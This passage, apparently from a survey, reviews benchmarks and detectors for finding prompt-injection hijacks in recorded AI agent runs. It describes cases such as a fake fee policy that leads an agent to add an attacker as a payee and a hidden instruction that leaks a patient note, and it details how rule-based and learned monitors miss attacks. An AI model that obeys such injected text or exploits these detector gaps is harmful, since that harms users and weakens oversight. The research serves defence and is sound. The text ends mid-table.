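| Partial hijack | Benign, injection point, one or two hijacked steps, benign | 1,500 |
| Delayed execution | Benign, injection point, benign, one hijacked step, benign | 900 |

A run counts as attacked if it has at least one hijacked step, which makes 44.2% of the dataset positive. In one full hijack, a user wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The agent checks the credit score and balance, then looks up the fees. The lookup result includes a fake policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address for verification. In the final step, the agent adds that address as a beneficiary of the account.

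The hard negatives contain similar language in legitimate work. In one, a user asks the agent to email two colleagues a summary of a project thread. The thread includes a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 transfer. The audit address belongs to the user's company, and the agent emails only the people the user named.

A program checked that every run used permitted tools and that its labels followed the required structure, but it could not check whether a step labelled "hijacked" served an attacker. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore used the same Llama model to review the finished runs, and it did badly. It approved 89.6% of the benign runs, but only 3.6% of the full hijacks and 6 of the 1,500 hard negatives. It often wrongly flagged the labels as out of order, and it classed the harmless audit requests as malicious. The researchers did not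 use its verdicts to filter the data. A manual audit of 1,200 runs found 99.6% correctly labelled, which is good evidence that the labels match the text, but not that real hijacks unfold in the same way.

The generator also left regularities that a detector could use as shortcuts:

- Of the observations that contain an injection, 28.9% name an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com.
- About three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000.
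- The injection arrives at the third step in 2,850 of the 3,136 full hijacks, and at the second step in nearly all other attacked or failed-attack runs.
- Banking has only 256 full hijacks, compared with 720 in each other domain, because its tools cannot send messages and the generator kept trying to forward data by email.

The invented users can also reveal a run's label. Each run has a "world" that specifies the user, their employer and their contacts, and in four of the five domains most worlds appear in only one kind of run. A lookup table that predicted the label from the world alone was right on 86.1% of test runs, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common class. Detectors don't necessarily depend on this leak, however. Abbasi and colleagues kept test worlds out of the training data and found no clear drop in AUROC for any of the detectors they tried.

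### The other suites

STAC, R-Judge, TraceSafe and ATBench are smaller collections, and only some of their content concerns injected text. The 483 STAC records that Kekatos and colleagues examined are all attack chains, so they can be used to measure a detector's recall but not its false-positive rate. ATBench has 1,000 synthetic runs, and its list of risks includes indirect injection. Like R-Judge, it gives each record a single safety label. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, both ATBench and R-Judge label runs as safe when the agent resisted an injection.

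TraceSafe takes existing tool-calling traces and edits one step in each to make it harmful. Two of its twelve risk categories are prompt injection, and it has no class for resisted attacks. The labels are very reliable because the editor knows exactly what changed. However, only one step changes, while a hijacked agent may keep serving the attacker for several more steps.

| Suite | Size | Source of the label | Share compromised or unsafe | What counts as a negative |
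|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as sampled by Abbasi and colleagues | 7,673 runs | Code that checks the environment's state | 85.4% without unsuccessful attacks, 29.9% with them | Benign runs, with unsuccessful attacks scored separately or added |
| INFUSE | 41,824 attacked and 720 benign runs | State check and language-model judge | 15.4% or 19.6% of undefended attacked runs | Attacked runs labelled not compromised, and benign runs |
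| OpenAgentSafety, as filtered by Zhang and colleagues | 303 runs | Agreement between a state check and a judge | 53.5% | Runs that both labels call safe |
| AgentDrift | 12,536 synthetic runs | Chosen before generation | 44.2% | Benign runs, hard negatives and failed attacks |
| STAC | 483 attack chains | Built as attacks | All are attacks | None |
| R-Judge | 569 records (Kekatos and colleagues used 571) | One safety label per record | Mixed | Safe records, including resisted attacks |
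| TraceSafe | About 1,080 traces | One step edited to be harmful | All edited traces | No resisted attacks |
| ATBench | 1,000 synthetic runs | One safety label per run | Mixed | Safe runs, including resisted attacks |

### What "compromised" leaves open

An agent can only resist an injected instruction if it has seen it. In the AgentDojo runs of Shahriyar and colleagues, the injected text reached the agent in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs (42%). In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted injections and other hazards in a set of simulated apps. With all the hazards present, the injected text reached the agent in 56.0% of runs, averaged over 16 models. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs where they had read it.

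If the agent never opens the poisoned message, the trace contains no injection, so the run is effectively benign for a detector. If the benchmark labels that run an unsuccessful attack, the detector's false-positive rate on unsuccessful attacks will probably look lower than it should. The problem is much smaller in Abbasi and colleagues' sample, where 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks contain at least one of five standard attack phrases. They used stronger models and removed the shortest runs.

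Benchmarks also differ on failed attempts. Suppose an agent obeys an injection and tries to pay the attacker, but the bank rejects the transfer. A check on the final state finds no payment and labels the attack unsuccessful. INFUSE's human annotators were told to count partial or unsuccessful compliance as compliance. Zhang and colleagues would exclude the run if the judge labeled it an attempt. An auditor repairing damage can give such a run lower priority, but one deciding whether the agent is safe to keep using should care about it nearly as much as a completed payment.

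Similar differences arise when the agent undoes an action. Lia and Dipta count an injection as followed even if the agent later reverses the action, and AgentDrift counts a partial hijack as an attack even though the agent returns to the user's task. A check that looks only at the final state could miss an access key that the agent added and then removed. Counting these runs as compromised is better for an audit, because the attacker may have used the key before the agent removed it.

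The share of compromised runs in a test set depends heavily on whether unsuccessful attacks count as "safe". In the AgentDojo sample, the same 2,294 compromised runs make up 85.4% of the test set if the negatives are only benign runs, and 29.9% if they also include unsuccessful attacks. R-Judge and ATBench use a single "safe" class, so false-positive rates can't be calculated separately for benign runs and unsuccessful attacks.

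An INFUSE agent may refuse to continue because it recognised an injection, because it lacked a permission, or because it believed a fake business rule that the attacker had planted to make it stop. A refusal of the last kind can be a successful denial-of-service attack. In an earlier version of the collection, the judge marked the user's task as unfinished in 98 of the 100 runs it labelled as refusals.

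Some harmful instructions come from people who aren't attackers. Lia and Dipta also had people in the simulated world, such as one of the user's contacts, ask the agent to change something the user had specified. Agents obeyed in 46.2% of the runs where they read the request, more than twice the rate for injected text. The user gets the wrong outcome in either case, but a benchmark that labels only planted attacks would not label runs where the agent obeyed such a request as compromised.

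## Rules over tool calls and the origin of their arguments

The simplest detectors are rules written in advance, such as "flag any payment that nobody approved". They need no training data, and an auditor can see exactly why a rule flagged a run. However, rules can use only what the trace records, and simple ones often cannot distinguish legitimate work from theft. Kekatos and colleagues measured how well such rules work on recorded runs, without rerunning any agents.

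### Checking that an approval came first

The method first turns each trace into a list of typed events. A program compares each tool's name with lists of keywords and assigns the call to a class of risky action. For example, "delete" and "cancel" indicate a destructive action, and "transfer" and "pay" indicate a financial one. The other classes are switching off a protection, sending data out, and operating or configuring a device. Names containing words such as "confirm" or "approve" become approval events. The program drops calls that only read data.

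Each of the five classes has one rule. The rule for destructive actions is:

□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )

The formula means that whenever the agent takes a destructive action on any object *a*, an approval for *a* must have come earlier in the run. The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some point in the past". The formula is written in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular objects, and "metric" means that it can set a time limit, such as requiring approval within the past 24 hours. MonPoly, a program for checking such formulas, reads the events in order and reports every violation.

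One attack chain in STAC makes four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. After conversion, only an approval followed by a destructive action remains, which satisfies the rule, so the attack goes unflagged. The converted events also identify only the chain, not the object the agent deleted. One approval would therefore satisfy the rule for every later risky action in the same chain, so the rule in this test is weaker than the formula.

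### What the approval rules flagged

On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, at least one of the five rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%). The benign rate is a rough estimate because there are so few benign runs (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The published counts also imply that the rules flagged 938 of the 4,749 unsuccessful attacks (19.8%). Of the 2,328 runs flagged in total, 1,354 were compromised, a precision of 58%, while 28% of all runs were compromised.

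The rules require approval before a risky action, but AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. Each rule therefore flags every action of its type, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would give the same verdicts. Attackers and users both want to move money and send data, so the rules catch attacks but also raise false alarms. The results for each suite show this effect.

| AgentDojo suite | Successful attacks flagged by any of the five rules | Benign runs flagged by any of the five rules |
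|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The rules detect 97.4% of attacks in banking, but they also flag about four in five legitimate banking runs. Travel runs contain few payments or outgoing messages, so the rules raise fewer false alarms there but miss most attacks. Results also vary with the agent's model. Across 22 models without a defence, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs.

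Matching tool names by keyword also causes errors. The first approval list contained "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "slack". Inviting a user to Slack therefore counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in that run. After Kekatos and colleagues fixed this and a similar error with read-only tools, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and firing on benign runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. Other reasonable tool classifications gave detection rates of 69.0% to 79.9% and firing rates on benign runs of 26.0% to 43.9%, so an operator should check the classification by hand before relying on the rules.

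On STAC, which has no benign runs, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). Most of the chains they missed ended in an action outside the five classes, such as a calendar change. On R-Judge, the rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%). Most unsafe R-Judge records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, which rules about action types cannot detect.

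Approval rules can do more when the system records approvals. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents and must have a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before it makes a destructive repair. The monitor blocked the repair when the approval was missing or out of date. The application validates the approval, so a claim of approval in the model's output does not satisfy the rule. The paper demonstrates this on a few constructed cases and gives no error rates.

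A monitor can apply ordering rules live or to a finished trace. Before a proposed call runs, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks whether it would break a rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use one set of rules for both live runs and finished traces. A finished trace allows a firmer verdict on rules about what must happen later. If a policy requires the agent to notify the customer after every refund, a notification that is missing partway through a run may still arrive. Once the run has ended, an auditor can call its absence a violation.

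### Checking where the payee came from

To reduce false alarms on payments, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "flag any transfer" with a provenance rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. In the banking example, the rule allows the transfer to the supplier and flags the one to the attacker. A similar rule for the workspace suite flags an email only if its recipient has never appeared in a directory field, such as a contact or meeting participant.

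| Single rule | Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any financial action | Banking | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | Banking | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any outgoing data | Workspace | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to an unknown recipient | Workspace | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

Each row is for one rule alone, so these percentages are not comparable with the suite results above, which count a run if any of the five rules flagged it.

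The provenance rule cleared five benign banking runs but also stopped flagging about 53 of the 576 successful attacks. In those attacks, the agent paid only accounts that the rule counted as known. The improvement on benign runs is small in absolute terms but recurs across models. False alarms on benign banking runs fell for 20 of the 22 models and rose for none. In a pooled test of 700 benign banking runs, the new rule cleared 75. The 700 runs repeat roughly 25 tasks with different models and defences, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar banking tasks than their number suggests.

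Provenance rules help less when the other generic rules stay in place, since another rule may still flag the run. When Kekatos and colleagues put both provenance rules into the full set and ran it on all four suites, the share of benign runs flagged fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection fell from 69.9% to 69.4%. The change is still worthwhile because it barely reduces detection, but it leaves nearly a quarter of benign runs flagged.

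A provenance check is unreliable if it relies on text that an attacker can write. The check can be fixed by treating an account as known only if a lookup issued by the agent returned it. For example, an account returned by get_transactions would qualify. A planted message that resembles a lookup result would not make an account known, because it isn't a response to any call. The repaired rule rejected every forgery in the researchers' test and flagged the same number of attacks and benign runs as before.

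Kekatos and colleagues note that the repair fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. An ordinary injection often arrives in the result of a genuine call, such as read_inbox, so the operator has to decide which tools count as trusted lookups and should exclude those that read mail from strangers. The repair also doesn't help with a legitimate new supplier whose account is not yet in the payment history. Kekatos and colleagues would require explicit confirmation for a new payee and tie each approval to an exact payee and amount, but AgentDojo's runs lack the fields needed to test this.

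### Separating the recipient from the message

A provenance rule also has to specify which part of a call it protects. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) separates the recipient, subject and body of an email, each of which could come from a web page, the user's request or the model's own reasoning. The distinction matters because users often want outside text in the body.

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. A rule that makes one decision about the whole call, based on whether any argument came from an untrusted source, treats this email the same as one whose recipient the page supplied. Fan, Li and colleagues prove that any such rule must therefore make at least one of two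 errors, blocking the legitimate email or allowing the one with the wrong recipient.

PACT, a system by Fan and colleagues, gives each argument a role and checks its source against that role. Recipients, commands and passwords need a trusted source, while message text may come from anywhere. When the agent combines values from several sources, PACT records all of those sources for the result and assigns it the lowest trust level among them. This keeps an attacker's address from becoming trusted by passing through an intermediate tool. In a controlled test, switching off the tracking between steps reduced the share of attacks stopped from 100% to 80%.

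PACT made no errors in 17 constructed cases where the researchers supplied the correct provenance, while two whole-call methods they reimplemented made eight and six. Provenance is much harder to establish automatically. PACT's automatic pipeline matches values exactly where it can and uses a language model for the rest. On 20 real tools, it identified the source of a value correctly 77.4% of the time and the role of an argument 87.1% of the time. An auditor is likely to have similar difficulty with an ordinary log, because most logs do not record where an argument came from.

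PACT is a live defence. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack on the three strongest agent models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 27 injection tasks, the published percentages correspond to only one or three successful attacks per model before PACT was added. PACT also lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on benign tasks from 59.8% to 46.4%.

PACT's guarantee does not cover attacks that put harmful text in a permitted message body, or attacks that make the agent call a dangerous tool using only trusted values. An injected instruction to pay a regular supplier twice would be an example of the second kind, because the illegitimate payment goes to a legitimate payee.

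*Agent-Sentry* (2026) has the agent declare the source of every argument as it makes a call. This avoids reconstructing the source afterwards, but it relies on declarations from an agent that may already be hijacked.

### Tracing text that the agent has rewritten

Exact matching works for an account number, which an agent has to copy character for character. Prose is harder to trace because agents summarise and reword it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note and include it in a research memo. The memo reveals the patient's illness and treatment without repeating the note's original phrases.

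NeuroTaint, an offline auditor, builds a graph of how content from untrusted tools could have reached each sensitive call, including through memory saved in an earlier session. It then checks the source text and the call's arguments for shared wording and similar meaning. It compares the whole source first and then smaller pieces, so that one malicious paragraph is easier to detect in a long page. If no text matches, a language model estimates whether the agent would have made the call without the source. NeuroTaint can also look for a unique marker that it adds to tool outputs, but this has to be set up before the run, so it won't work on old logs.

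Cai and colleagues tested it on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. They compared it with their version of FIDES, which treats any path from an untrusted tool to a sensitive one as strong evidence of influence.

| | Influenced calls found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
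| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 50.5% | 54.0% |

On InjecAgent, an older benchmark of injected instructions, both methods scored close to 100% on precision and recall. A crude path rule can therefore score as well as a much more careful one on a benchmark with few legitimate runs that follow the same path as the attacks.

TaintBench measures influence, not whether a run was compromised. A research assistant that summarises a web page in a report is doing its job, even though untrusted text reached the report, so the auditor also needs a rule about which influences are allowed.

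The benchmark also assigns labels by scenario, regardless of what happens in a particular run. When the researchers replaced the GPT-4.1-mini agent with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. They attribute such drops partly to stronger agents refusing the harmful step. Those runs count as misses for the detector even though the influence never reached a sensitive call.

### Dependency graphs in AgentArmor

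The payee rule checks one argument of one type of call. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) tracks influence through the whole run by treating the trace like a computer program. It converts the trace into a graph whose nodes include the user's request, observations, tool names and arguments. A language model infers from the context which earlier text led the agent to choose each tool and which text supplied each argument.

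Each source has an integrity label of high, medium or low. The label passes along the links, and a node with several sources takes the lowest of their labels. Fixed rules then check whether low-integrity text has influenced something it shouldn't have.

In one example, a user asks for emails from Alex, and one email tells the agent to send Alex $10. The language model links both the choice of the payment tool and its arguments to that email. The email has low integrity, so the payment breaks a rule. The graph also traces the choice of tool, so this approach could catch an unwanted payment to a known payee, which the simple payee rule would allow.

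Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo with the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o that Kekatos and colleagues used. It detected 93% of successful attacks with a false-positive rate of about 2%. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the figures were 85% and 8%. These are far better than the results of the five approval rules, but the two studies are not directly comparable:

- AgentArmor's false-positive rate varies by type of attack, so its clean cases apparently include unsuccessful attacks. The closer comparison for the approval rules is their 19.8% on unsuccessful attacks rather than their 29.3% on benign runs.
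- Kekatos and colleagues used AgentDojo's own checks of the final state to decide which attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues used a language-model judge that also recognises partly completed attacks.
- AgentArmor relies on a language model to draw the graph, so it can make mistakes that a formula over recorded events cannot. Wang and colleagues accept that attackers might exploit such mistakes.

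The gap is still large enough to suggest that tracing influence is much more useful than listing risky actions, but tracing is slower. AgentArmor took about 21 seconds in its paper's timing test, mostly to build the graph, while MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second on the STAC log.

AgentArmor did much worse on the attacks AgentDojo calls "direct", detecting only 40% of those that succeeded. Wang and colleagues trace most failures to tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. By default, AgentArmor then trusts the file, including anything an attacker has added to it. An operator can turn this trust off, which catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate work. Provenance alone cannot separate the legitimate instructions from the malicious ones, because both come from the same file. AgentArmor also cannot detect denial-of-service attacks, since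 its graph has no node for the agent stopping early.

Graphs based only on shared data can also miss calls that take no arguments, because no argument links them to the other steps. In the attack described by Yao and colleagues, where the agent registers an attacker's SSH key, this applies to two of the four malicious calls, reading received emails and clearing the working memory. AgentTracer links them through the agent's recorded reasoning. It correctly located where the injection entered in 94.2% of cases, even with 9,000 ordinary tool calls mixed into the logs. But it starts from a call that someone already considers suspicious, so it helps investigate after another detector has raised the alarm. It also depends on reasoning that the hijacked model wrote.

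## Detectors trained on earlier runs

Many detectors learn from recorded runs instead of using hand-written rules, which miss whatever their author did not think of and need revising when the agent gets new tools. An anomaly detector learns what an agent's normal runs look like and flags departures from them. It needs few or no examples of attacks, but it tends to raise false alarms on unfamiliar legitimate work. A supervised detector learns from runs already labelled as compromised or clean, and it may miss attacks that differ from the ones in its training data.

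### Learning an agent's workflow

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the normal workflow of an agent that repeatedly does one kind of task. The detector needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can log these, so the operator doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

Their example is a clinic's triage agent. It looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description, and then calls one tool for each department it recommends. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may call orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. TraceAegis builds a model of normal behaviour from such runs in three steps:

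1. It gives each tool a level, based on how early the tool appears across all the runs. The symptom lookup gets level 1, the analysis level 2, and the departments level 3. Tools on the same level can come in either order.
2. It splits each run into short units that pass through the levels once. The run for the patient with ankle pain becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
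3. A language model extracts the condition behind each unit, for example that knee pain led to orthopaedics. It then merges the conditions of units that use the same tools into a general rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it into units in the same way. It flags the run if any unit has never appeared before, for example because the agent recommended a department before looking up the symptoms. If every unit has appeared before, it checks the conditions. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this second check, even though the calls came in a normal order. Detecting the compromise in the three-call banking example would also depend on the second check, since the legitimate and compromised runs make the same calls in the same order.

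Liu and colleagues tested the detector on runs by the triage agent and by an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs follow an unseen sequence of calls, and the other half a familiar sequence with something wrong in the content. Abbasi and colleagues report that about half of the runs in the test were abnormal, and the false-positive rates below are calculated from that share.

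| Language model used by TraceAegis | Agent | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Triage | 96.7% | 96.3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Procurement | 93.0% | 93.3% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Triage | 92.7% | 97.0% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Procurement | 94.0% | 93.3% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Triage | 72.2% | 93.3% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Procurement | 76.7% | 71.3% | 22% |

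The choice of language model matters, but the learned workflow also adds a lot. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B to judge the procurement runs without TraceAegis, its recall was 49.0%, at a similar precision. Removing the hierarchy hurt performance the most, lowering the F1 score on triage runs with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.948 to 0.499. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and is high only if both are high.) Without the hierarchy, the language model merged visits to several departments into one muddled rule and left some of them out.

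Not every abnormal run is compromised. Liu and colleagues count a tool that mistakenly sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry as an anomaly, although no attacker is involved. In their second test, which is closer to an audit for attacks, a technology company's red team tampered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs with a disturbed sequence of calls.

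In one of these attacks, a hidden payload in a public repository's configuration file made the agent write its report before it verified the code. It also replaced a web address with a script that opened an outside connection. A search for suspicious phrases would probably miss the change in the order of steps. The 94% catch rate covers only the attacks, so it doesn't show how many of the company's ordinary runs an analyst would have had to check.

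### Agent-Sentry's three layers

*Agent-Sentry* starts from the idea that an agent built for one purpose, such as a bank's assistant, doesn't need an unlimited range of behaviour. An email agent can forward a message and then delete it, for example, but users rarely want this, and an attacker might do it to cover their tracks. The system learns the usual range from earlier runs. It trains on successful attacks as well as benign runs, so it is only partly an anomaly detector. (AgentSentry, without the hyphen, is a different system.)

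The revised version of the system checks each action in up to three layers:

1. A classifier looks at the structure of the run. It uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and reads 17 features, such as which tools the agent called before and what share of the arguments came from untrusted text. If the estimated probability of an attack is below 0.33, the action goes ahead. At 0.66 or above, the system blocks it. Anything in between goes to the second layer.
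2. An allowlist holds recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier benign runs. The action goes ahead if each such value is on the list or the system can verify its source. Actions that contain only free text go to the third layer, because no list could cover every possible message.
3. A language model decides the remaining cases. It reads the user's request, the proposed action, the recent calls and short excerpts of the untrusted text that supplied the arguments.

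Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called bills.txt, which contains a new account number. The first layer finds that the account number came from an untrusted source, and the second finds that it isn't on the list. The language model can still allow the payment, because the user asked for it. If an attacker has added "use this account instead" to the file, the model should detect that the file contains a command, which a bill shouldn't, and block the payment. The researchers acknowledge that this fails against a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

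They also built an alternative first layer from eleven hand-written checks. A program searches the training runs for combinations of these checks that occur only in attacks or only in benign runs, and turns those combinations into rules.

Agent-Sentry is a live defence, but the researchers evaluated it by replaying recorded runs. In their own benchmark, seven agents produced 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 runs in which an attack succeeded. The researchers also collected 126 benign runs and 544 successful attacks on the original tasks of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. The table gives averages across the seven agents, with Agent-Sentry trained on four fifths of a benchmark's runs and tested on the rest.

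| Test runs | First layer | Attacks blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | XGBoost | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | Rules | 95.3% | 10.7% |
| Original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | XGBoost | 91.2% | 30.9% |
| Original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | Rules | 93.2% | 12.9% |

On Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, the per-agent results imply a precision of about 95% with XGBoost and 88% with the rules. XGBoost did much worse on the original tasks, which the researchers attribute mainly to the small number of benign runs. Even with a tenth of their own benchmark added to its training data, it blocked nearly a third of legitimate runs.

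These results are less favourable than the headline figures. An earlier version of the paper reported that Agent-Sentry stopped over 90% of out-of-bounds attacks and let through up to 98% of benign runs. In the revised version's best result on the original tasks, it blocked 94.3% of attacks and let through 95.1% of benign runs. But the researchers fitted the rules for that result to the same runs they tested them on, so it doesn't show how well the rules would work on new runs.

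The test data also leave out unsuccessful attacks. A run counts as benign only if it contains no injection, and as malicious only if the injection worked. The published false-positive rates therefore don't measure how often Agent-Sentry flags an agent that read an injection and ignored it.

The XGBoost version is fast because it sends only 3.1% of actions to the language model. On the researchers' benchmark, the language model alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and 2.0% of benign runs with a carefully tuned prompt, but 75.5% of attacks and 18.0% of benign runs with an untuned one. The learned layers therefore seem to matter mostly for speed and for reducing dependence on a good prompt.

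### Three detectors that learn from benign runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network on 5,752 normal runs. The network reads a run's steps in order and compresses them into a vector of 128 numbers. It learns to place this vector close to the vector for the user's task and far from those for other tasks, which it does badly when the plan doesn't suit the task. At the same time, it learns to reconstruct the steps from the vector, which it does badly when the plan is incoherent.

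Using both objectives gave an F1 of 0.92 on the validation data, compared with 0.82 and 0.75 when using only one. Simpler methods that averaged the steps of a run reached at most 0.69 on the test data, because a few odd steps hardly change the average.

The main test has 1,000 normal runs and 836 runs into which GPT-5 inserted one to three out-of-place steps. Trajectory Guard reached 94% precision and 91% recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. But most of the inserted steps don't look much like hijacks. In one run, an agent handling a customer's roaming charges starts searching for new applications to download.

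Advani also tested the detector on 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and it flagged 86% of them. This test had no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The detector also did worse on longer runs, with F1 falling from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, because the vector is the same size however long the run is.

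Some detectors are trained to find ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a model to find failed tasks, wasted steps and agents that continue after they should have stopped. The model's precision of 82.9% and recall of 82.5% therefore don't show how well it detects attacks.

Praetor and Skynet are two other detectors from 2026. As Abbasi and colleagues describe them, Praetor represents permitted behaviour as an automaton, essentially a map of which calls may follow which, and checks arguments by comparing text embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Skynet turns each run into a graph and uses an encoder trained on graphs of benign runs to recognise runs that differ from them.

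Praetor's evaluation measures how often attacks succeed and how often benign tasks fail, rather than precision and recall. Skynet's measures both of those, along with false-positive rate, on test sets in which 16.5% to 59.0% of runs were anomalous. Praetor's benign runs come from one dataset and its attacks from another, and Skynet's normal and anomalous runs also come from different sources, so a detector can do well on either test by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. One strength of Praetor's evaluation is that it includes attackers who adapt to the detector, which none of the other ten evaluations examined by Abbasi and colleagues did.

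### When legitimate work changes

A long-standing objection to anomaly detectors is that legitimate work also varies. A user who pays a new supplier or combines two familiar jobs for the first time is departing from past behaviour, even though there is no attack.

TraceAegis allows for some of this variation. It accepts tools on the same level in any order, and because it checks short units instead of whole runs, a new combination of familiar units can pass. The model of permitted behaviour grows as the operator adds normal runs, and Liu and colleagues designed it so that new runs never remove a relation it has already learned. If a hijacked run got into the training logs, its pattern would therefore stay in the model as normal behaviour.

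Agent-Sentry acknowledges that no collection of runs will cover all legitimate behaviour. It assumes that new behaviour will appear gradually, so the operator can update the system from time to time. Between updates, ambiguous cases should go to the language model instead of being silently misclassified.

Their own results only partly support this answer. When they trained Agent-Sentry on their benchmark and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, the XGBoost version blocked 35.6% of benign runs, about ten times its usual rate. They attribute this partly to how users phrase requests. In the original tasks, users typically tell the agent to pay the bill in a file without giving the account number, which is in the file. In the new benchmark, most requests name at least one sensitive detail, such as the account. A harmless change in phrasing can therefore look like an attack.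 The version with rules can miss attacks, because it allows any action that matches no rule, so some unfamiliar actions never reach the language model.

Anomaly detection is therefore most plausible for agents with a narrow, stable workflow, like the triage agent, and much less plausible for a general assistant whose users keep making new kinds of requests.

### DriftNet: a label for every step

Pinjari and Saint-Germain designed DriftNet to report where an attack entered a run and which steps it corrupted, in addition to whether the run was compromised. It is a supervised detector and learns from the step labels in AgentDrift, their synthetic dataset. It processes a run as follows:

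1. It writes each step as a line of text containing the tool, the agent's reasoning, the arguments and the observation. A sentence encoder turns this line into an embedding of 768 numbers. The encoder is "frozen", meaning that training doesn't change it.
2. It adds four numbers based on the user's known world, which includes their organisation and contacts. These record whether the arguments contain an email address, whether they contain one from outside that world, a scaled measure of the outside addresses, and whether there is an outside web address.
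3. A small transformer with fewer than two million trainable parameters reads the sequence. Its attention mechanism lets it interpret each step in light of all the others, both earlier and later.
4. One output averages over the steps and gives the probability that the run is compromised. The other gives each step one of AgentDrift's four labels: benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection.

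In the loan example from AgentDrift, the fee lookup returns a fake policy with an outside address. The four extra numbers are all zero at this step because the agent's arguments are still harmless. They become 1, 1, 0.33 and 0 in the next step, when the agent adds the address as a beneficiary. DriftNet can then link the suspicious action to the text that prompted it.

Both outputs train together, and the total loss is the error on the run's verdict plus the error on the step labels. Failed injections make up only 2.1% of steps, so a model could mislabel them all with almost no effect on the loss. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore weight errors on failed injections by 2.81 and errors on benign steps by 0.08.

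### Measuring whether it found the right steps

Pinjari and Saint-Germain use two measures of localisation, both averaged over attacked runs. Injection-point exact match is 1 if the steps the detector labels as injection points are exactly the true ones, and 0 otherwise. The overlap of the hijacked span compares the predicted set of hijacked steps, Ĥ, with the true set, H:

overlap = |Ĥ ∩ H| / |Ĥ ∪ H|

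If steps 4, 5 and 6 were hijacked and the detector labels steps 5, 6 and 7, the two sets share two of the four steps they cover together, so the overlap is 0.5. A perfect prediction scores 1.

The researchers kept the test tasks out of the training data and tried 20 configurations of the model. The configurations' F1 scores on validation data differed by only 0.011. They then ran the chosen model once on 1,722 test runs. It flagged 763 of 775 compromised runs (98.5% recall) and wrongly flagged 14 of 947 others (a 1.5% false-positive rate), for a precision of 98.2% and an F1 of 0.983. It found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs, with an average overlap of 0.979.

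As a baseline, they trained a deliberately crude logistic regression on the same data. It uses six surface features, such as the number of steps, the number of outside recipients and matches with a list of 26 suspicious keywords.

| Kind of run | Test runs | Flagged by the baseline | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
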